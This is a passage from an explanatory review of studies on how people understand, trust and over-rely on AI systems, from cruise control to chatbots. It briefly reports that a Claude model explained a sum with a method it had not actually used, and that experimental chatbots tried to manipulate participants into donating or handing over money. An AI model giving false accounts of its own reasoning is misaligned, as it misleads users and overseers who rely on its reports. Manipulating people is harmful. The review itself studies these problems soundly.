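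The change in each group's knowledge is less informative than it looks, because a group chosen for its low final scores will include some people who were unlucky on the last test and so appear to have got worse. The final scores don't have this problem. After half a year of driving, about a third of the owners were confident but poorly informed, and their driving had not made this obvious to them.

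Carney and colleagues asked the owners every week whether the car had behaved in a way they didn't understand. This question misses cases in which a driver brakes for a stalled car out of habit and never finds out that the system would not have braked. Careful drivers may therefore learn less about the system's limits, just as a chatbot user who looks up every important fact elsewhere may never see the chatbot get one wrong.

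The researchers also compared the owners with two groups from an earlier experiment, one with almost no training and one with a short but thorough introduction. The owners scored higher than the group with almost no training but lower than the trained group. In a simulator, the trained group also reacted faster than the owners to a slow motorcycle that the system failed to detect. This suggests that a short lesson can prepare drivers better than six months of use. But the researchers had used screening as well as training to form the earlier groups, so part of the difference may come from who was in them.

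In a small experiment reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023), 16 newcomers to adaptive cruise control drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Some drivers, chosen at random, met only routine difficulties, such as slow traffic, while the others also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. Both groups came to understand the system better, but the drivers who met only routine difficulties took four sessions to reach the level the others reached after one.

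Sixteen people is a very small sample, and the drivers may have just learned the answers to particular test questions from the rare events. Still, the result fits the other driving studies. How much people learn about a system's limits seems to depend more on whether they see it reach those limits than on how long they use it.

### How trust changes after an error

People often lose a lot of trust in a system when it makes a mistake, and regain it slowly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people bet repeatedly on whether an AI system's answers were right. The system stated how confident it was, and players learned the outcome. A few confidently wrong answers damaged both trust and performance, and recovery was very slow.

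Someone who is learning well from experience would be expected to lose a lot of trust after an early error and to regain trust slowly after an error. Suppose a person starts with no idea how reliable a chatbot is. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that its next answer is right is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *r* is the number of right answers so far and *n* is the number of all answers. After 19 right answers the estimate is 20/21, or about 95 percent. One error lowers it to 20/22, or about 91 percent, and it takes 20 more right answers to bring it back to 95. If the error comes after only two right answers, the estimate falls from 75 to 60 percent.

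Real chatbots change over time and make more errors on some kinds of question than on others, and the formula does not account for either. Someone who lost trust in 2023 because a chatbot invented a reference has good reason to test a 2026 model afresh, and someone who saw a chatbot fail at geography has learned little about how well it answers cooking questions.

People's expectations also affect how they respond to errors. In Beggiato's simulator study, trust grew steadily among drivers who had read an accurate account of the system's problems, even though they encountered those problems while driving. Among drivers whose description had omitted the problems, trust fell over the three drives and did not recover. The system behaved identically for both groups. Drivers who expected the failures could treat them as part of how the system works, while the others had reason to suspect that the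 description had omitted other things too.

Expectations similarly influenced people who tried a chatbot in daily life. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 27 Swedish and Norwegian adults aged 18 to 30 to use My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks in 2024. The participants had little experience with it, and answered open questions after one week, halfway through and at the end. Those who thought of My AI as a search tool were often disappointed by its answers, while those who thought of it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecise ones.

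Over the month, some participants found it increasingly natural to ask My AI things, while others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies or advertising. Many accepted its dinner suggestions but did not trust it on scientific facts. One participant called the chatbot "she" but still used it only for inspiration, because "You can't verify that what she is saying is correct". Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust.

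Landerberg and colleagues recruited people they knew and did not check which answers were correct. Their participants were cautious about facts, which seems sensible, but they could have rejected correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### What people think a language model knows

Researchers can test whether trust in a language model is justified by comparing people's confidence in its answers with how often those answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) did this in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. Participants saw a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

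People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. They also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the researchers could by using the model's internal probabilities. The model's output therefore left out information about its reliability that those probabilities contained.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A detailed explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to write fluently at length about an unfamiliar subject, but a language model can easily do this whether or not what it writes is accurate. Participants were judging the model by a rule that works fairly well for human experts but not for language models, and they could do this without consciously believing that the model was like a person.

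When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved on both measures, so participants could use good cues when they had them. The experiment doesn't show whether months of ordinary use would teach people to ignore length, because it measured judgements of individual answers and not how those judgements change with experience.

### When a better system makes people worse

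People who have learned where an AI system fails can lose the benefit of that knowledge when its developer improves the system. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this before today's chatbots existed. Participants repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and learned from the results when to rely on it. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the person and the system less accurate together if the new version made errors where the old one had been reliable.

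In a hypothetical example, a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. Its user has learned to recognise the other ten and works them out alone, so together they get all 100 right. An update then fixes nine of the ten errors but introduces five new ones, so the system now gets 94 right. The user still works out the same ten cases and accepts the system's answers to the other 90, five of which are now wrong. Together they now get 95 right, fewer than before the update, even though the system is more accurate.

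Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the new version keeps 85 of the 90. A user who had never learned where the old version made errors, and accepted everything, would gain four correct answers from the update, while a user with a better mental model of those errors would do worse than before.

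Chatbot users rarely know a system's errors this precisely, so an update probably causes fewer problems for most of them. But it could matter a good deal to people who use a chatbot for one narrow task every day and have stopped checking the parts it always gets right.

### Developers who use AI more and trust it less

Programmers use AI heavily and can often test what it produces, so they have better opportunities than most people to learn how far to trust it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks tens of thousands of them every year whether they use AI tools and whether they trust the accuracy of the output:

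| Stack Overflow Developer Survey | Use AI tools or plan to | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 76% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 84% | 33% | 46% |

These surveys don't follow the same developers over time, and developers choose whether to take part. But a change in who responded can't easily explain the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025. In 2025, 16 percent of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to. If none of them trusted AI and everyone else trusted it at the 2024 rate of 43 percent, overall trust would still have been 36 percent.

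Developers' trust fell while the tools were getting better at programming. If their trust had been about right in 2023, it should have risen. The fall could still be an improvement in calibration for either of two reasons. Trust may have been too high at first, before people learned how often plausible code fails. Or developers may have started giving the tools harder work, so that the share of bad results rose even though the tools had improved. The 2025 survey offers some support for both explanations, since about two-thirds of developers complained of AI answers that were almost right. People don't usually notice such errors until they try to use the code.

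But people's trust can also fall without their judgment improving. Developers who used to accept every suggestion might start rejecting a fifth of them at random. Their overreliance would fall from 100 to 80 percent and their underreliance would rise from 0 to 20 percent. The total would still be 100, so they would be no better at telling good code from bad. They would report lower trust in a survey, but so would developers who had learned exactly which suggestions to reject, so researchers couldn't use the survey to tell the two groups apart.

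Experienced developers were the most distrustful in 2025, and 20 percent highly distrusted the output. They should be the best at finding errors in code, so their distrust is more likely to rest on evidence. They may also have more to lose if a machine takes over work they are good at, or they may work on large old programs where the tools perform worse.

People can use a tool more while trusting it less, because trust is only one reason to rely on it. A developer may let an AI tool write a first draft because they plan to test it, and also because everyone else on the team uses it. To find out whether developers have become better at judging which suggestions to trust, researchers would need to give them a set of suggestions every year, some with known errors, and record which ones they accept.

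### Which answers go unchecked

Beggiato's simulator experiment is the most direct evidence that a wrong idea of a system affects how people supervise it. While the cruise control was on, drivers also did a visual task that took their eyes off the road. Drivers who knew about a limitation did less of this task when the limitation became relevant. Drivers whose description of the system omitted it carried on as usual the first time and cut back only on later drives, after they had seen the system fail. Drivers given false warnings did less of the task at first, but this effect had weakened by the second drive.

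People in these studies looked for errors where they expected them. If chatbot users do the same, their ideas about how chatbots work should predict which errors they miss. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks everything up would check whether a source is biased or out of date, but not whether it exists. Someone who believes that programmers wrote its rules might test it once and assume it will always give the same answer, as a calculator does. Someone who thinks of it as a clever person would check the difficult parts of a report and skip the simple ones, because a person who can explain tax law can usually copy a table correctly. Researchers could test these predictions by planting different kinds of error in a chatbot's answers and comparing which ones each group catches.

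A user can also ask the chatbot how it reached an answer, but its reply is more generated text and may not describe what happened. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic examined the calculations inside its model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

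People who read such an account seem likely to believe it, since Steyvers and colleagues found that even padding in an explanation raised readers' confidence. The office workers, however, paid little attention to the true information on their screens about what the system had sensed. This may be because a few words and an icon are easy to ignore or to fit into a theory one already has, whereas a chatbot answers the user's own question in full sentences. Opening the pages a chatbot lists is a better way to find out whether it searched the web before answering than asking it.

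## Experiments that explain or describe the system to its users

Drivers seem to have learned more about the limits of cruise control from a short lesson than from six months of owning it. Researchers have also tried giving people lessons about chatbots, or just a sentence or two describing what the chatbot is like.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) randomly gave each of 310 people one of three descriptions of a mental health chatbot: it cared about users' wellbeing, it would try to deceive them, or it had no motives. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. For 160 people the chatbot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA,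 the early pattern-matching program.

Most people believed what they were told about the chatbot, unless they were told it was manipulative. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 percent of those told it was caring thought so afterwards, and 79 percent of those told it had no motives believed that. Only 44 percent of those warned about manipulation thought it was manipulative. Liu suggests that the warning made people suspicious in general and left them to form their own opinion.

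Here are the average ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot, from 1 to 7, in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' supplementary tables:

| Statement | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

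Compared with the neutral description, the caring description raised these ratings by half a point to a full point. The manipulative description lowered trust by about 0.8 points and barely changed the other ratings. The groups didn't differ detectably on whether the chatbot was generally helpful.

Participants may have been repeating what the researchers had just told them. If that were the whole explanation, the descriptions should have changed ratings of ELIZA too, but its average trust ratings were all between 1.8 and 2.1. But ELIZA is an imperfect check, because its users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, and few people would call such a program empathetic just to be polite. A description probably has more influence when it fits the chatbot's behaviour. Current chatbots are fluent enough to fit almost any description, but their users have had years to form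 their own opinions.

### Did the first impression reinforce itself?

The researchers also used two automated measures to score how positive each message was. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI is caring become more positive towards it, which makes its replies more positive. Pataranutaporn said the opposite happens when people think it is manipulative.

The data support the negative loop better than the positive one. Among people who judged GPT-3 manipulative, both their messages and its replies grew more negative, by at most about 0.1 over a typical conversation on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those who judged it caring, its replies became slightly more positive, though the change was clear on only one of the two measures. These users' own messages didn't become more positive on either measure, so a change in their tone can't easily explain the improvement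 in the replies.

These comparisons also group people by what they concluded about the chatbot, not by what the researchers had told them. Someone may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because their conversation went badly. Comparing the randomly assigned groups would better test whether a description starts the loop.

Later experiments have varied the description in other ways without repeating this one. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the description changed how much of a mind people saw in the model. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI less when writing if they were told about values it might have. Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to follow users for longer, because half an hour is too short to tell whether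 a description still matters after a month of use.

### A two-hour workshop for teenagers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, and revising it.

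Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
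| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

If we treat the prompts as advice, accepting a poor one counts as overreliance and rejecting a good one as underreliance. The two rates add up to about 77 percent for the workshop group and 88 percent for the others, compared with 100 percent if prompts were accepted at random. The workshop group therefore chose a little better, but on a formal measure of telling good prompts from poor ones, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The evidence is stronger that these pupils did something about a bad answer once they had it. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

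The pupils' questionnaire answers about trust in ChatGPT, its usefulness and similar matters barely changed after the workshop and did not correlate with how well they did on the problems (r = 0.01).

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. They didn't test whether pupils remembered how language models work or whether they checked facts in other sources. They also cite a 2025 school study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The two results are compatible because pupils have a reason to ask again when a vague prompt gets a vague, unsatisfactory answer, but may not notice when a recommendation is wrong.

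### Adults who play the part of the model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had adults act out a language model's training. In a game of about 15 minutes, players predicted the next token, imitated example answers, and chose between two acceptable replies to earn a reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants, who lived in the US, then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel.

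The odds of going along with the chatbot were 42 percent lower for the players. If half of the control group had gone along with it, about 37 percent of the players would have. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 65 percent lower odds. The experiment also involved no real money.

Players also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 in the control group. Yet people with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded, so the gain in self-rated knowledge doesn't explain the effect. Trust in AI doesn't explain it either, because it fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups. The game included examples of manipulation and showed how language models use emotional appeals. Players may simply have learned to recognise these tactics, which doesn't require knowing anything about tokens.

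The players resisted the charity appeal as well as the attempt to take their money, so they may have become harder to persuade in general rather than better at recognising manipulation. However, they rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, so they hadn't become suspicious of everything.

Fan and colleagues tested people immediately, and neither they nor Clerc and colleagues know how long the changes last. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed up on a course in which 87 university educators learned about AI's capabilities and limits and built chatbots for their own work. The researchers collected more than 17,000 messages from 214 of these chatbots over a year and a half. They found that the educators' tests didn't match what users later did, so people can evidently learn that chatbots need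 testing without learning what to test for.

Even a lesson that people remember can go out of date. Dangol and colleagues argue that existing lessons for children encourage some misconceptions about the limits of the newest models' reasoning. A child who has learned that AI can't solve an unfamiliar puzzle now has to unlearn it, and physics students have shown how hard unlearning can be. Teaching children how to test the chatbot they use should stay useful for longer than teaching them a list of its weaknesses.

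### Warnings, uncertainty and labels

Companies can also put information about a chatbot's limits in the product, where users will see it when they need it. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes reaches everyone, but it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. Most US adults already say that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

A chatbot that expresses uncertainty about a particular answer gives its user more information than the permanent notice does. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers began with something like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence. Expressing uncertainty only helps if the model is less sure of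 its wrong answers than of its right ones, because hedging at random would be no more informative than the notice.

Explanations are less useful for this purpose. According to the same summary, explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. A reader can open a source and see whether it supports the answer, but an explanation may come from the same process that produced the mistake. Sources could still strengthen the belief that a chatbot looks everything up.

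Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't reliably make them harder to influence. Fan and colleagues cite two recent studies in which messages remained persuasive even when labelled as AI-written or possibly biased. A label on a single message differs from repeated reminders during months of conversation with a companion chatbot, but both give information that most chatbot users already have. In the Searchlight survey, only 6 percent thought that a hidden human writes the answers. Reminders may be more useful to young children, or to people who don't realise they are talking to a chatbot.

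Users might also benefit from knowing how well a system performs the tasks they use it for. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes plain summaries of what to expect from a model, since a benchmark score of 85 percent is of little use to an ordinary user. These summaries would improve people's functional knowledge without first teaching them how the system works.

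### Why people who know less may be keener on AI

Lessons may also make AI less attractive. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports a series of studies in which people who scored lower on a quiz about AI were usually more willing to use it. Among 1,006 US adults, preference for AI over a human was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra correct answer out of 25. Someone with five more correct answers would be about half a point less keen on having AI write a funny story or suggest what to do on a date.

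In the five studies that tested individuals across a general set of tasks or products, quiz scores accounted for between about 0.5 and 10 percent of the differences in willingness, based on calculations from the published statistics. The researchers also found the same link when they compared countries, but there were only 27 countries, with many other differences between them, so this provides little evidence about individuals.

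Low scorers were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for part of the link. In one study they considered AI less capable and feared it more, so they weren't keener because they thought better of it. The link reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. For example, low scorers were keener on having AI write an opinion column, while high scorers were keener on having it check a news outlet's sources.

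Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. In the study of how often people had used AI tools, the average was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and do badly on the quiz, so they would look like a frequent user who knew little about AI. Tully and colleagues screened out inattentive people in several studies, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the Rutgers survey found that daily AI users knew very slightly more than other people. Tully and colleagues asked about image generators, design services and meditation apps as well as writing assistants, so the two surveys partly measured different habits.

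The main limitation of these studies is that they measured people's knowledge without trying to change it. They suggest that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, but people who study AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, acting out a model's training reduced trust no more than watching a history video did. Being less willing to have AI write a love poem is also a matter of taste, and doesn't show that someone would be better at catching AI's mistakes.

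### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of oneself

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested whether people know how well they do with a chatbot's help. They gave 246 US adults 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, people without AI averaged 9.5.

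Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. The researchers acknowledge that this effect is small. Someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their score by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant did. Two other parts of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical skill, had no significant link with overestimation.

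The literacy scores were also self-ratings, unlike Tully and colleagues' quiz. People who rate their knowledge of AI highly may also rate their logic highly, whatever their actual ability. The result is therefore better evidence that people who are confident about one ability tend to be confident about another than that learning about AI makes people misjudge themselves. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, a co-author of the study, suggesting that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems.

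Participants also overestimated the chatbot, and using it made their estimates worse. Beforehand, they thought ChatGPT alone would solve 16.5 of the problems on average, and afterwards 17.7, but it averaged 13.7. Some impossibly high answers must have inflated the average estimates, but estimates also rose in the groups whose answers looked normal. Nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so they had spent about 40 minutes reading plausible arguments and counting them as successes. In a second study of 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for judging their own performance accurately, but participants still overestimated it.

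Knowing more about AI may matter less than one would expect. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), AI literacy hardly changed the link between students' reliance on AI and their view of their own work. Students who relied on it heavily thought their writing was more original, and this link was slightly stronger among those with higher literacy. Students who depended on it also felt more capable, but that link was slightly weaker among those with higher literacy. Each effect explained less than 1 percent of the differences between students.

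### Which part of a folk theory changed

The experiments changed different things, and left much of what people believe untested:

| What people received | Mechanism knowledge | Motives they attributed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the chatbot's motives (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Not tested | Changed, more easily for the better | Tone changed, but perhaps not because of the description |
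| A workshop with practice (Clerc and colleagues) | Taught but not tested | Not tested | More follow-up questions, fewer poor prompts accepted |
| A game about training (Fan and colleagues) | Higher self-ratings, no quiz | Hotel chatbot seemed more truthful | Less often persuaded |
| An answer that expresses uncertainty | Not tested | Not tested | Fewer wrong answers accepted, depending on wording |

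A single sentence changed people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives, and a lesson of two hours or less could change how they used it. Neither result shows that anyone stopped believing that chatbots look up their answers. The internet radio experiment is still the clearest case in which explaining a mechanism improved people's predictions, but it involved a much simpler system. To separate the effects of explanation and practice with chatbots, researchers could give one group only the explanation and another only the practice, then some months later show both groups answers with planted errors. If the practice-only group caught as many errors as the other group, people wouldn't need a correct theory of chatbots to use them carefully.
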